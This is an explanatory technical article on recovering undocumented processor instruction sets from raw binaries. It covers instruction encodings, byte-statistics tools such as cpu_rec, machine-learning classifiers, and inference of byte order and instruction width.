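# Inferring undocumented instruction sets from raw binaries and hardware microbenchmarks

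## What an instruction set is and what recovering one requires

An instruction set architecture (ISA) defines the instructions a processor accepts, how each is encoded in bits, and what each does. All software reaches the processor as these encoded instructions. Manufacturers usually describe the ISA in a manual, which developers of compilers, debuggers and security tools work from. Some processors have no public manual, and some manuals have gaps. Engineers examining malware, maintaining old firmware (the software inside a device) or tuning programs for such a processor have to work out the missing details from other evidence.

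### Machine code and its fields

Machine code is a program in the form the processor reads, a long run of bits in groups of eight called bytes. Engineers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, so 11010111 becomes d7. The encoding is the rule that maps an instruction to its pattern of bits. Some of the bits, called the opcode, select the operation, such as addition. Others give the operands, the registers, constants or addresses that the instruction acts on. A register is a small storage slot inside the processor. A field is a group of bits that carries one piece of information, such as a register number.

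The MIPS processor family has an unusually regular instruction encoding. According to the user's manual for the MIPS R4000 chip, every instruction is 32 bits long, and there are three main formats.

| Format | Fields from highest bit to lowest, with widths in bits | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| R (register) | op 6, rs 5, rt 5, rd 5, shamt 5, funct 6 | arithmetic on two registers |
| I (immediate) | op 6, rs 5, rt 5, immediate 16 | arithmetic with a constant, loads, stores, branches |
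| J (jump) | op 6, target 26 | jumps to a fixed address |

The fields rs, rt and rd each hold a register number, which takes five bits because MIPS has 32 general registers. The field shamt holds a shift distance, and an immediate is a constant stored in the instruction itself. Kalamazoo College's *MIPS Instruction Formats* gives the example `addi $t2, $s3, 4`, which adds 4 to the contents of $s3 and puts the result in $t2. Its encoding is 001000 10011 01010 0000000000000100. The first six bits select "add immediate", the next five are 19, the number of register $s3, the five after that are 10, the number of $t2, and the last sixteen hold the constant 4.

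Even this tidy encoding has features that would trouble someone without the manual. In `addi`, the destination register comes first in the assembly text but second in the encoded word. An addition of two registers starts with 000000, as do many other R-type instructions, and only the funct field at the end of the word (100000) identifies it as an addition. The rt field holds a source register in that instruction but the destination in `addi`. The five bits after rt are a register number in the R format and the top of a constant in the I format, so their meaning depends on the opcode. A field may also hold a different number from the one in the assembly text. For example, `j 1028` jumps to address 1028, but its target field contains 257, because MIPS instructions sit at multiples of four bytes and the encoding drops the two zero bits at the end of the address.

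In a fixed-width instruction set such as MIPS, anyone who knows where the code starts knows where every instruction starts. Other instruction sets have variable-width instructions, so a reader has to decode each one to find the beginning of the next. Instructions for x86, the family of most desktop and server processors, run from 1 to 15 bytes (Domas, 2017, *Breaking the x86 ISA*). Starting to decode one byte too late can produce a different but plausible program. Some instruction sets fall in between, such as RISC-V, an open design with 32-bit instructions and an optional set of 16-bit ones.

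Byte order, or endianness, is the order in which memory holds the bytes of a larger value. A big-endian machine puts the most significant byte at the lowest address, and a little-endian machine puts the least significant byte there. Pettersen and Morrison (2024), in *Call Graph Discovery in Binary Programs from Unknown Instruction Set Architectures*, give the example of an instruction 0x1234, which a big-endian machine stores as 12 34 and a little-endian machine as 34 12. The `addi` instruction above is 22 6a 00 04 in big-endian order and 04 00 6a 22 in little-endian order. The R4000 can use either order, depending on a setting at reset. Someone who assumed the wrong order would read the `addi` opcode as 000001 instead of 001000 and draw wrong conclusions about the instruction's other fields.

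An assembler is a program that turns instruction text into machine code, and a disassembler turns machine code back into text. *A Natural Language Processing Approach for Instruction Set Architecture Identification* (Sahabandu, Mertoguno and Poovendran, 2022) lists the instruction set, the instruction length and the byte order as what a disassembler needs before it starts. Treating text and machine code as matching one to one, as introductory accounts such as Pettersen and Morrison's do, is a good first approximation, with exceptions that matter when recovering an instruction set. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with $\mathbb{F}_2$ Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) reports different 128-bit instruction words that NVIDIA's disassembler prints as the same text, so in those cases the text alone does not determine the bits.

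### Five things that can be unknown

"Recovering an instruction set" can mean several tasks, depending on what is unknown. An engineer may know the processor but not how its instructions are encoded, or may understand the encoding but not what many of the instructions do. The table lists five unknowns, using MIPS as the example, and gives the main evidence for each.

| Unknown | What the answer looks like for MIPS | Evidence that bears on it |
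|---|---|---|
| Which processor the code is for | MIPS, as opposed to ARM or x86 | the bytes alone, compared with code for known processors |
| How instructions are laid out | 32 bits each, in a particular byte order | the bytes alone; execution, for the length |
| Which bits mean what | op in the first six bits, rs in the next five | a vendor's assembler or disassembler, or tables inside such tools |
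| What each instruction does (its semantics) | `addi` adds a constant and signals an overflow | execution with known inputs; names in vendor tools, as hints |
| How long it takes | using a loaded value at once costs extra cycles | timing measurements |

The first unknown is often easy to settle, since the header at the start of a program file normally records the processor. Sahabandu and colleagues point out that the header may be missing after a partial download, and that attackers tamper with it. The code still gives evidence of the processor, because compilers produce the same common instructions repeatedly, and these leave typical byte patterns. If instructions have a fixed width, the code also has patterns that recur at regular intervals. Andreassen and Morrison (2024), in *Discovery of Endianness and Instruction Size Characteristics in Binary Programs*, compared program files with shifted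 copies of themselves and generally found the strongest match when the shift was a multiple of the instruction width.

Bytes alone are much weaker evidence about meaning, because they come without labels. The frequency of 001000 in a MIPS program, for example, does not show that it stands for addition. Function calls are one partial exception, because they leave a visible pattern in a program's layout, which additions do not. An instruction whose operand keeps pointing to places just after a likely "return" instruction is probably a call, and Pettersen and Morrison used this idea to search for calls.

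To learn what individual bits mean, engineers therefore look for an oracle, which is anything they can query for a trustworthy answer about an unknown encoding, such as a disassembler. In the `addi` example, flipping the last bit of 10011 gives 10010, and a disassembler would then print $s2 instead of $s3. That query shows that the bit belongs to the first source register, and a few dozen more would map the whole instruction.

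The disassembler's text is only a hint about what an instruction does. The MIPS instruction `addiu` has the same fields as `addi` and an opcode that differs in one bit. According to MIPS, the only difference is that `addiu` never raises an overflow exception, the signal a processor gives when a result does not fit. An experimenter who ran both instructions on small numbers would see identical results and might record them as duplicates. Running an instruction on the real chip is the best available test of what it does, but the test covers only the inputs the experimenter tries.

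Execution can also show whether an instruction exists. Domas ran large numbers of candidate byte strings on x86 chips and watched for the exception that the processor raises when it meets an undefined opcode. This revealed which instructions existed and how long they were, but not what they did. Domas could only suspect that several of them duplicated known instructions. The method also requires a chip that detects undefined opcodes. According to *Undocumented 8086 instructions, explained by the microcode* (2023), Intel's 8086, the first x86 processor, had no circuitry for this and did something in response to every pattern. The article traces what those patterns do from the chip's microcode, the internal steps that carry out each instruction. Opening up a chip to study it directly can reveal details that no software test can, but Pettersen and Morrison describe the procedure as costly, slow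 and potentially damaging to the hardware.

Timing is the one property that may not affect a program's results. On the R4000, if an instruction uses a value immediately after another instruction loads it from memory, the hardware waits extra cycles and the answer is still correct. An engineer can detect the wait with a microbenchmark, a very small program that measures one property of the hardware. Here it would run the two instructions many times, once with the second depending on the load and once with the two independent, and compare the cycle counts.

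A partially recovered instruction set can be useful. Gai's assembler for NVIDIA GPUs reproduced the executable code of 3,225 program files byte for byte without any model of what the instructions compute. Gai leaves testing a program's behavior to other tools.

### Why the manual is missing

Some manufacturers keep the information to themselves. Andreassen and Morrison name proprietary instruction sets as a common case. Domas notes that VIA does not publish programming manuals for its x86 processors the way Intel and AMD do, and had to rely mostly on those two companies' manuals to judge which VIA instructions were undocumented.

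Some instruction sets are partly documented, such as those of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA publishes a specification for PTX, an intermediate language that its software translates into SASS, the native machine language, which changes between GPU generations. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities*, the reference for its disassembler, lists SASS instructions with descriptions of a few words each, such as "FP32 Add" for FADD. Its tables for the Turing and Ampere generations omit the bit layouts needed to write these instructions in machine code. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) overstates the gap when it says that NVIDIA provides no information about SASS.

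Other instruction sets belong to no physical chip. According to the security news site WeLiveSecurity (2022), a process virtual machine is an ordinary program that runs other programs written in a virtual instruction set. Java works this way, and its instruction set is public. Malware authors use the same technique to hide what their code does. *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2009) describes attackers who translate a malicious program into a randomly generated instruction set and ship it with an emulator, the program that interprets it. Nobody outside the group that made the instruction set has ever had a description of it, and the next piece of malware can use a new one. But the analyst has the emulator, which must contain the rules for carrying out every instruction.

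Published manuals can also leave instructions out. The 8086 has an instruction, now usually called SALC, that fills a register with zeros or ones according to the result of earlier arithmetic. Intel did not mention it until 2017. *Undocumented 8086 instructions, explained by the microcode* says Intel probably left it out as a copyright trap, since a rival chip with the same hidden instruction would have been evidence of copying. When Intel sued NEC over its compatible processors, it looked for the instruction in NEC's chip and did not find it. POP CS, another omitted instruction, changes the region of memory from which the processor reads its program but not the position within that region, which makes it nearly useless. It exists because its bit pattern matches the one that the decoder uses for three useful instructions, and removing it would have taken extra circuitry. Manuals for modern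 chips can also have gaps that last for years. Domas found a group of instructions that ran on an Intel processor from 2012, and about half of them were missing from Intel's manuals until December 2016.

### The comparison with neural networks

An ordinary disassembler already contains a list of opcodes and fields, but someone who studies a trained neural network has no such list. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. A researcher with access to the network can record as many activations as needed, but doesn't know what the numbers represent. A feature is one thing that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the list. A feature basis is a set of such directions, each meant to stand for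 one feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory and its features to variables, and argues that it is essential to divide activations into parts that people can understand separately. Single neurons would be convenient parts, but Olah considers many of them unsuitable, so researchers try to learn the directions from data, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. People who recover instruction sets have also started without a vocabulary and ended with one that works, so their experience may be a precedent. But a processor's designers decided what each instruction means, whereas even the term "feature" has no settled definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability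 for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the concept "central yet elusive". Whether the precedent is a good one depends on what made the recovery of instruction sets succeed, and on how many of those conditions hold for a neural network.

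## Identifying a known processor from byte statistics

A file with a missing or wrong header often contains code for a documented processor, and the only unknown is which one. The security blog lolcads (2024) describes Cisco router software whose header names an obscure and incorrect processor. An engineer can load such a file into a disassembler and try each processor until the output makes sense, but this is slow, and mistakes are common. *Towards usable automated detection of CPU architecture and endianness* (Kairajärvi, Costin and Hämäläinen, 2019) cites studies in which wrong identification caused about 10% of the failures in analyzing firmware from connected devices. Statistical tools shorten the search by comparing the file's bytes with code for known processors.

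### Why each instruction set has its own byte statistics

Common instructions produce typical byte patterns because some of their bits rarely change. On ARM, the top four bits of a 32-bit instruction hold a condition, which is usually 1110 (e in hexadecimal), meaning "always execute". Clemens (2018), in *Automatic Classification of Object Code Using Machine Learning*, therefore expected ARM code to contain many bytes that start with e. In 64-bit x86 code, instructions that work on 64-bit values have an extra first byte that starts with hexadecimal 4. A byte histogram, which counts how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, shows both patterns.

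Operands vary from program to program, so the method depends on opcodes making up enough of the code. Clemens estimated the opcodes' share of the code by dividing the length of the opcode by the average length of an instruction, which gives about 19% for MIPS (6 bits out of 32) and about 30% for 32-bit x86, where an opcode takes at least one byte and an instruction averages 3.4 bytes. Even if all MIPS operands were random, one byte in four would depend heavily on the opcode.

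Neighboring bytes are even more informative, because one byte in an instruction limits what the next is likely to be. Many x86 functions begin with the bytes 55 89 e5, which set up the function's working memory, and PowerPC functions often end with 4e 80 00 20, a return. Granboulan (2017), in *cpu_rec.py*, lists such sequences but prefers to compare whole distributions, since a program that lacks one typical sequence will still contain others. Granboulan's sample of little-endian ARM code came from an old version of gcc, which typically ended functions with 1e ff 2f e1. The tool also recognized programs compiled with a later version, although most of them did not contain that instruction.

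However, the compiler can affect the result. For the 6502, the Apple II's processor, Granboulan had only code compiled with cc65. That code was so regular that the tool learned to recognize the compiler instead of the processor, and it failed on the Apple II's built-in software.

### How cpu_rec works

Granboulan, who worked at Airbus, wrote cpu_rec to identify unusual processors from little data. The tool starts from a reference corpus of machine code files, each named after its architecture. The 2017 version covered 72 architectures, including Cray supercomputers and the virtual instruction set of the OCaml programming language. About 100 kilobytes of instructions are enough for each architecture, though more than 500 is better. Many entries come from a single program. When Granboulan could not find a program to download, it was often possible to compile an open-source library for the processor.

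For each architecture, cpu_rec counts the bigrams (pairs of adjacent bytes) and trigrams (three bytes in a row) and divides each count by the total for its type, which gives two distributions. The bigram distribution also defines a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next byte depends only on the current one. The probability that byte b follows byte a is the frequency of the bigram ab divided by the total frequency of all bigrams that start with a.

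The tool then makes the same counts for the unknown code and measures their distance from each architecture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the share of bigram x in the unknown code and Q(x) is its share in the corpus for one architecture, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the bigrams in the unknown code. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The architecture with the smallest divergence is the best match.

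The formula can be derived from the probability of the unknown code under each architecture. If the code's N bigrams are treated as independent draws from Q, the probability of the whole sample is the product of Q(x) raised to the power N·P(x), over all x. Taking the base-2 logarithm and dividing by −N gives the cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x). Subtracting the sample's own entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), leaves D(P‖Q). The sample's entropy is the same for every architecture, so the architecture with the smallest divergence is the one that makes the sample most probable. Multinomial naive Bayes, a standard text classification method, makes the same independence assumption, and Granboulan found that it gave the same answers in practice. Granboulan chose the divergence because its size also gives some measure of confidence.

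To illustrate the calculation, suppose machine code had only two byte values, A and B, and the corpus contained two architectures.

| Bigram | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 | Unknown code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| AB | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| BA | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Half of the bytes are A in both architectures, so a byte histogram cannot distinguish them, but bigrams can because B follows A 80% of the time in Architecture 1 and only 20% of the time in Architecture 2. The divergence of the unknown code from Architecture 1 is 2 × 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) + 2 × 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.40), or about 0.04 bits per bigram. The same sum for Architecture 2 gives about 0.84 bits, a difference of 0.80 bits. In a sample of 20 bigrams, this would add up to 16 bits, making the sample 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times more probable under Architecture 1 than under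 Architecture 2.

Many of the 65,536 possible bigrams and about 16.8 million possible trigrams never occur in the corpus. If Q(x) were zero for a bigram in the unknown code, the divergence would be infinite. To avoid this, Granboulan adds a small uniform distribution to each architecture's counts. When an architecture has little data, this correction makes its distribution too flat, and the tool suggests that architecture for other processors' files. Granboulan compensates by adding the same small files to the corpus several times, which reduces the weight of the uniform part.

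A firmware file also contains text, tables and other data, so cpu_rec moves a 4,096-byte window along the file and looks for the best-matching architecture at each position. For small files the window shrinks, to as little as 128 bytes, and the results become less reliable. The output is a list of regions with an architecture for each. In a Windows system file for PowerPC, for example, the tool correctly found a 313,344-byte block of PowerPC code, but it also mislabeled 2,048 bytes of an address table as code for IA-64, Intel's Itanium processor.

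That error is typical. The byte statistics of IA-64 and OCaml code resemble those of ordinary data. Granboulan made the tool reject OCaml matches unless the divergence is very small, but added no such rule for IA-64 because the results were usable without one.

The labels in the corpus depend partly on which instruction sets the statistics can distinguish. In the slides *cpu_rec.py, un outil statistique pour la reconnaissance d'architectures binaires exotiques* (2017), Granboulan jokingly defines an architecture as whatever cpu_rec recognizes. Granboulan tried to train the tool on two versions of the SPARC instruction set separately, but merged them into one entry because it mixed them up. The 32-bit and 64-bit forms of x86 have separate entries because the extra prefix bytes make them easy to distinguish.

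### Classifiers trained on labeled programs

Granboulan published no accuracy figures for cpu_rec. Others have measured how well byte statistics work by training classifiers on thousands of labeled programs. Clemens compared ten standard classifiers. In *ELISA* (2018), De Nicolao, Pogliani and colleagues improved one of them, logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each architecture and turns it into a probability. Kairajärvi and colleagues repeated both experiments on a larger dataset. They released the dataset with their code and described it again in *ISAdetect* (2020).

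| Work | Programs | Architectures | Features | Accuracy on code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens | 16,785 | 20 | 256 byte frequencies and 4 byte-pair counts | 92.2–98.3%, depending on the classifier |
| De Nicolao and colleagues | 15,290 | 21 | the same, plus typical starts and ends of functions | 99.8% |
| Kairajärvi and colleagues | 67,285 | 23 | 293, including all of the above | 96.5–99.7%, depending on the classifier |

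Later work using the third dataset counts 66,685 programs in it. Kairajärvi and colleagues summarize their result as over 98% for all classifiers, but only nine of the ten they list exceed that figure.

The four byte-pair counts indicate endianness. Without them, Clemens's classifiers could not separate big-endian from little-endian MIPS code, because a histogram ignores the order of the bytes. With logistic regression, adding the counts raised the F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 being perfect) for the two MIPS variants from about 0.47 to 0.88. NVIDIA's GPU code had the lowest score, 0.52, but Clemens had only 17 samples of it. De Nicolao and colleagues used 133 samples and reached 0.97.

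De Nicolao and colleagues also tested their classifier on cLEMENCy, an instruction set that the organizers of a hacking contest had designed to defeat analysis tools. Its bytes have nine bits, so the eight-bit units in an ordinary byte count don't line up with them. The classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.93 with only 20 programs, because any stable pattern is enough for it, whether or not the pattern corresponds to anything in the instruction set.

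Longer byte sequences can help here, as they do in cpu_rec. Sahabandu and colleagues used sequences of one to three bytes and gave less weight to those that occur in many programs, such as runs of zeros. This gave 99% accuracy on 12 architectures, compared with 91% for byte histograms with hand-picked patterns. Granboulan had tried the same weighting in cpu_rec, but it made the tool much worse, perhaps because its corpus was small and uneven.

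These accuracies are for clean code from a narrow range of sources. Nearly all the programs came from the Debian Linux distribution, and Clemens used only samples compiled with gcc, except for the GPU code. In most tests, the researchers also used file headers to extract the code, which an engineer with an unlabeled file cannot do. Kairajärvi and colleagues trained classifiers on code alone, then tested them on complete programs, including headers and data. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did best on this test, but its accuracy fell to 90.1%. The support vector machine, which had been the best on code alone, fell to 73.2%, and naive Bayes fell to 42.0%.

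Training on complete programs restored the accuracy to more than 97% for every classifier Kairajärvi and colleagues tried, and to 99.2% for the best. De Nicolao and colleagues had reported similarly high scores on complete programs, probably because they too had trained on them for that test. But all the files in the ISAdetect experiments were Linux programs in the ELF format. A classifier trained on them may have learned what the data in an ELF file looks like, and raw firmware often has no such structure. Kairajärvi and colleagues left other formats to future work, and De Nicolao and colleagues did not test real firmware because they had no reliable labels for it.

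### Short, compressed and mixed files

An investigator may have only a fragment of a program, such as a piece of malware from a damaged disk. Two of the classifiers Clemens tested approached 90% accuracy with only 16 bytes, but Clemens drew those bytes at random from the whole code section, so they could come from 16 different instructions. A real 16-byte fragment would hold about four MIPS instructions. De Nicolao and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using unbroken fragments and eight architectures. They needed 128 bytes for an F1 score of 0.90 and 512 bytes for 0.95. In the experiments of Kairajärvi and colleagues, the best classifiers also needed 128 bytes to reach 90%, and another was still at 75% with 4,000 bytes.

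Compression and encryption remove these patterns. Good compression makes every byte value about equally common, whatever the processor. Engineers detect this by computing the entropy, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of byte value i. Entropy runs from 0 bits for a constant block to 8 for an even mix, and many tools divide it by 8 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The documentation of *cpu_rec* advises users to check the entropy first and to ignore the tool's answer if the entropy is above 0.9 on that scale. In its examples, the largest blocks of PowerPC, x86 and Alpha code have values between about 0.74 and 0.81.

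Malware and some firmware use packed programs, which consist of compressed code and a short routine that unpacks it. Remigio, Bertani and colleagues, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Binary*, ran the ELISA classifier on 1,745 packed Debian programs and got an F1 score of 0.20. The classifier labeled almost nine out of ten files as armhf, a variant of ARM. They then divided each file into 256-byte blocks and deleted those with an entropy above 6.3 bits, which left mainly the unpacking routine. The score rose to 0.72, and on packed programs from real firmware it rose from 0.33 to 0.89. The method needs some plain code to classify, so it fails on fully encrypted files.

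In a file with code for several processors, a small section can be hard to identify. Granboulan's slides include a Mac program with versions for PowerPC and two forms of x86 in one file. cpu_rec found only the PowerPC version, because the x86 versions had 748 and 565 bytes of code and the window was 4,096 bytes long. When Granboulan extracted the 64-bit x86 version into its own file, cpu_rec used a smaller window and recognized the code.

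Engineers still use cpu_rec and programs derived from it. In 2024, lolcads released coderec, which applies the same comparison to about 80 processors and plots the results along the file. The program *cpu_rec_rs*, by trou, is a faster version of cpu_rec. trou warns that false matches are common in small files and tells users to check the answer with a disassembler.

*Identification d'images de micrologiciels* (Iooss, 2025) compared eight file-identification tools on 12 firmware images for microcontrollers, small chips that combine a processor with memory and other circuits. Magika, a deep-learning tool, labeled three of the images as CD-ROM images. Only cpu_rec named a processor. It found the right processor family for 11 of the 12 images but labeled the one for the Raspberry Pi Pico, an ARM device, as IA-64, possibly because that image's format mixes code with headers and padding.

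Even a correct family can be too vague. Eight of the images were for ARM chips that run only Thumb code, a compact form of ARM instructions, and cpu_rec labeled them all armhf, a label it had learned from Debian programs for larger ARM processors. Iooss points out that more than 4,000 microcontroller models run Thumb code. To identify chips more precisely, Iooss used manufacturers' documentation to write rules for ARM and AVR microcontrollers, and contributed them to `file`, a standard identification program. Firmware for the Thumb chips, for example, normally begins with a table of addresses, and the chip's memory layout limits what those addresses can be. The fourth byte is normally 20 because the first address points into working memory. A further script looks for the addresses of built-in devices that the code uses, and eliminates chip models that have no device at those addresses. Such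 rules are precise, but writing them requires understanding the chip.

### Processors missing from the list

The most serious failure occurs when the processor is not in the corpus, because some architecture always has the smallest divergence, even if none is correct. In the two-letter example, suppose that code from a third processor has the bigram AA 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Its divergence is 1.57 bits from Architecture 1 and 0.37 from Architecture 2. Architecture 2 is therefore the closer match by 1.20 bits, a wider margin than the 0.80 bits of the correct match earlier. The only warning is the divergence of 0.37 itself, which is about nine times that of the correct match. A fixed limit on the divergence would catch this case, but it could also reject correct matches for short samples and unusual programs, which can have high divergences too.

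Some tools can report that nothing in their corpus fits. cpu_rec prints "None" if its bigram and trigram results favor different architectures. coderec accepts the best match if its divergence is more than two standard deviations below the corpus average, or more than one if bigrams and trigrams agree. Both rules remove many spurious matches, but neither Granboulan nor lolcads measured how often they accept a match when the true processor is missing from the corpus. coderec's rule seems vulnerable to this error when the corpus contains a close relative of the missing processor, since the relative's divergence would be well below the average.

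ELISA has no such option and always returns the architecture with the highest score. The classifiers of Clemens and of Kairajärvi and colleagues likewise assign every file to one of their 20 or 23 classes, so their accuracy figures don't measure performance on unfamiliar processors. In *Binary Analysis with Architecture and Code Section Detection using Supervised Machine Learning*, Beckman and Haile (2020) trained a set of classifiers on seven architectures, then tested it on code for the Motorola 68000 family, which was not among them. It identified the code as PowerPC. Beckman and Haile count this as a success because they consider the two close relatives. Motorola did help develop PowerPC, but the encodings are so different that a PowerPC disassembler would produce nonsense from the file. Instructions for the 68000 vary in length, while PowerPC instructions are all 32 bits.

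Granboulan's slides describe a better outcome with four firmware files for an industrial controller made by B&R Automation. In one file, cpu_rec recognized only a few tiny regions, which it labeled IA-64. Granboulan then added one of the four files to the corpus, and the tool matched the other three to it. The manufacturer later explained that the device used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, which the company had programmed itself. Granboulan had correctly grouped the four files, but the new corpus entry was only a name attached to a set of byte frequencies. It did not show the instruction length, which bits formed the opcode, or even whether the files contained instructions.

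## Inferring the layout of an unknown instruction set from bytes alone

When a processor isn't on any list, as with B&R's industrial controller, an analyst has no reference code to compare the file with and must rely on regularities that many instruction sets share. Compilers divide programs into functions, programs contain many small numbers, and jumps lead to places inside the program. These regularities often reveal the byte order, the instruction width and the control-flow instructions, but much less about what the other instructions compute.

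### Assumptions about how compilers lay out code

When malware comes with an invented instruction set, the analyst can study both the emulator and the program it runs. Chernov and Troshina (2012), in *Reverse engineering of binary programs for custom virtual machines*, proposed starting with the program, because its bytes can reveal part of the instruction set before the tedious work on the emulator begins. They presented the method at REcon, a reverse engineering conference.

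The method relies heavily on functions, the parts of a program that other parts can call. A call instruction jumps to the start of a function, and a return instruction at the end jumps back. The analyst first separates code from data and finds the entry point, where execution begins, using any documentation that exists. The analyst then searches for instructions in roughly this order.

| Instruction | Assumption that helps to find it |
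|---|---|
| Return | It is the last instruction in the code, and it separates one function from the next |
| Unconditional jump | Execution starts at a fixed address |
| Call | It resembles a jump, occurs in the startup code and often leads to the place just after a return |
| Relative and conditional jumps | Some of the bits make sense as a distance from the next instruction |
| Load and store | Copying a value within memory takes a load followed by a store |
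| Arithmetic and logic | These instructions often prepare the condition for a conditional jump |

Each step can use the results of earlier ones. For example, the startup code usually contains several candidates for the call instruction, and Chernov and Troshina keep the one that fits the rest of the program. They also estimate how many registers the machine has and how wide they are.

In his 2016 REcon talk *Black box reverse engineering for unknown/custom instruction sets*, David Carne applies similar reasoning to a real chip, the ADF7242 radio transceiver from Analog Devices. He had a firmware module of only 1,369 bytes for the chip's undocumented processor. The module began with a series of similar two-byte entries, followed by a series of three-byte entries. Firmware often starts with a table that directs the processor to the right code after a reset or an interrupt, and the table can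 contain either addresses or jump instructions.

Carne first considered whether the two-byte entries were addresses. Read as big-endian, they would point to places one byte apart, which leaves no room for code. Read as little-endian, they would point to places 256 bytes apart and soon run past the end of the module. Relative jumps fit much better. Each entry starts two bytes after the previous one, and if it jumps to the matching three-byte entry, its target is three bytes after the previous target. The jump distance should therefore grow by one with each entry, as it does in the file.

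The three-byte entries were jumps to absolute addresses, and they started with the byte 0f. Carne plotted the two bytes that followed every 0f in the module and found two groups of values, one near 0 and the other near 32,768. Such a small processor was unlikely to need so many addresses, so the top bit probably distinguished two instructions, a jump and a call. Without that bit, all the values were plausible addresses. Carne then counted the bytes immediately before the targets of the calls. The value 0a was by far the most common, so it was probably the return instruction. Chernov and Troshina had worked in the opposite order, identifying the return first and using it to find the call.

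Many compilers put padding or constants between functions, so the return may not be directly before the next function. For such code, Carne removes the padding and counts how often each byte value occurs in the ten or so bytes before each target, giving more weight to the closest bytes. The return is usually among the three highest-scoring values.

### Byte order from four byte pairs

An analyst can often find the byte order without identifying any instructions. Clemens used four byte pairs: 00 01, 01 00, ff fe and fe ff. They work because programs contain many small numbers. As a 32-bit value, the number 1 is 00 00 00 01 in big-endian order and 01 00 00 00 in little-endian order. Similarly, −2 is ff ff ff fe in big-endian order and fe ff ff ff in little-endian order. 0 and −1 don't help because all their bytes are the same.

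A single byte pair doesn't prove the byte order. For example, the big-endian numbers 1 and 4 stored consecutively are 00 00 00 01 00 00 00 04, which contains both 00 01 and 01 00. But a big-endian 1 always contains 00 01 and produces 01 00 only if the next byte is zero, so the frequencies of the two pairs differ over a whole file.

Andreassen and Morrison trained nine standard classifiers on these frequencies from the ISAdetect programs. To imitate an unknown processor, they left one architecture out of the training data, tested the classifier on that architecture's programs, and repeated this for every architecture. The result is the average accuracy across architectures, which they compared with a baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The table includes their two tests of instruction width, which used the cpu_rec corpus.

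| Property | Test data | Baseline | Best classifier | Range over nine classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte order | 66,685 programs | 55.6% | 99.4% | 91.2–99.4% |
| Fixed or variable width | 43 files | 58.1% | 86.0% | 67.4–86.0% |
| Width, if fixed | 25 files | 68.0% | 88.0% | 72.0–88.0% |

They also tried the frequencies of all 65,536 possible byte pairs, using 100 programs per architecture to save computing time. The best classifier reached 98.6%, and the worst 66.8%. Most pairs carry little information about byte order, and having so many makes it easy for a classifier to learn patterns specific to the architectures in its training data.

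The 99.4% is strong evidence that the four pairs work on Linux programs, but raw firmware may be harder. Andreassen and Morrison used complete files instead of code alone because headers and data also depend on byte order. An ELF header, for example, contains a four-byte version number that is always 1, and other tables in the file contain many more small numbers. An analyst who has only code would lack these clues, and the paper gives no result for that case.

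The test architectures were also more familiar to the classifiers than a truly unknown processor would be. When the researchers left out SPARC, its 64-bit version remained in the training data, and the same was true of several other families. Andreassen and Morrison consider their results conservative because no classifier had seen the architecture it was tested on, but a classifier could still have learned from that architecture's relatives. MIPS is a better test because the big-endian version has only little-endian relatives in the data, so a classifier that relied on family resemblance would get it wrong. Results for each architecture would settle whether the classifiers relied on resemblance, but the paper reports only averages.

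### Instruction width from autocorrelation

To find the instruction width, Andreassen and Morrison use autocorrelation, which measures how well a sequence matches a shifted copy of itself. For a shift, or lag, of k bytes, let x be the file without its last k bytes and y the file without its first k bytes. Both have n bytes, and the autocorrelation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them:

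f(k) = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / √( (nΣx² − (Σx)²) · (nΣy² − (Σy)²) )

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if large bytes in x line up with large bytes in y, and close to −1 if they line up with small ones. (The paper's own formula starts y one byte too early, but the library function the researchers used does not.)

Four MIPS instructions are enough for an example. They load two values from memory into registers and store them at other addresses:

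8f a2 00 10 &nbsp; 8f a3 00 14 &nbsp; af a2 00 18 &nbsp; af a3 00 1c

In decimal, the bytes are 143, 162, 0, 16, 143, 163, 0, 20, 175, 162, 0, 24, 175, 163, 0 and 28. For a lag of 4, n is 12, and the sums are Σx = 1,008, Σy = 1,053, Σxy = 156,789, Σx² = 151,812 and Σy² = 162,841. The numerator is 820,044 and the denominator is about 825,244, which gives a correlation of 0.99. Shorter lags give much lower values.

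| Lag in bytes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 0.03 | −0.98 | −0.04 | 0.99 |

At a lag of 4, each byte lines up with the byte in the same position of the next instruction, so opcodes line up with opcodes and zeros with zeros. At a lag of 2, the large opcode bytes line up with the zeros.

Real programs are far less regular. In the Andreassen and Morrison data, the average autocorrelation for fixed-width instruction sets stays below 0.25 at every lag, although it has clear peaks at multiples of four bytes. Variable-width instruction sets have lower peaks. The researchers therefore gave each classifier the whole series of autocorrelations, up to a lag of between 32 and 1,024 bytes, instead of simply picking the highest value. They used it to predict first whether the width was fixed and then, if so, what it was.

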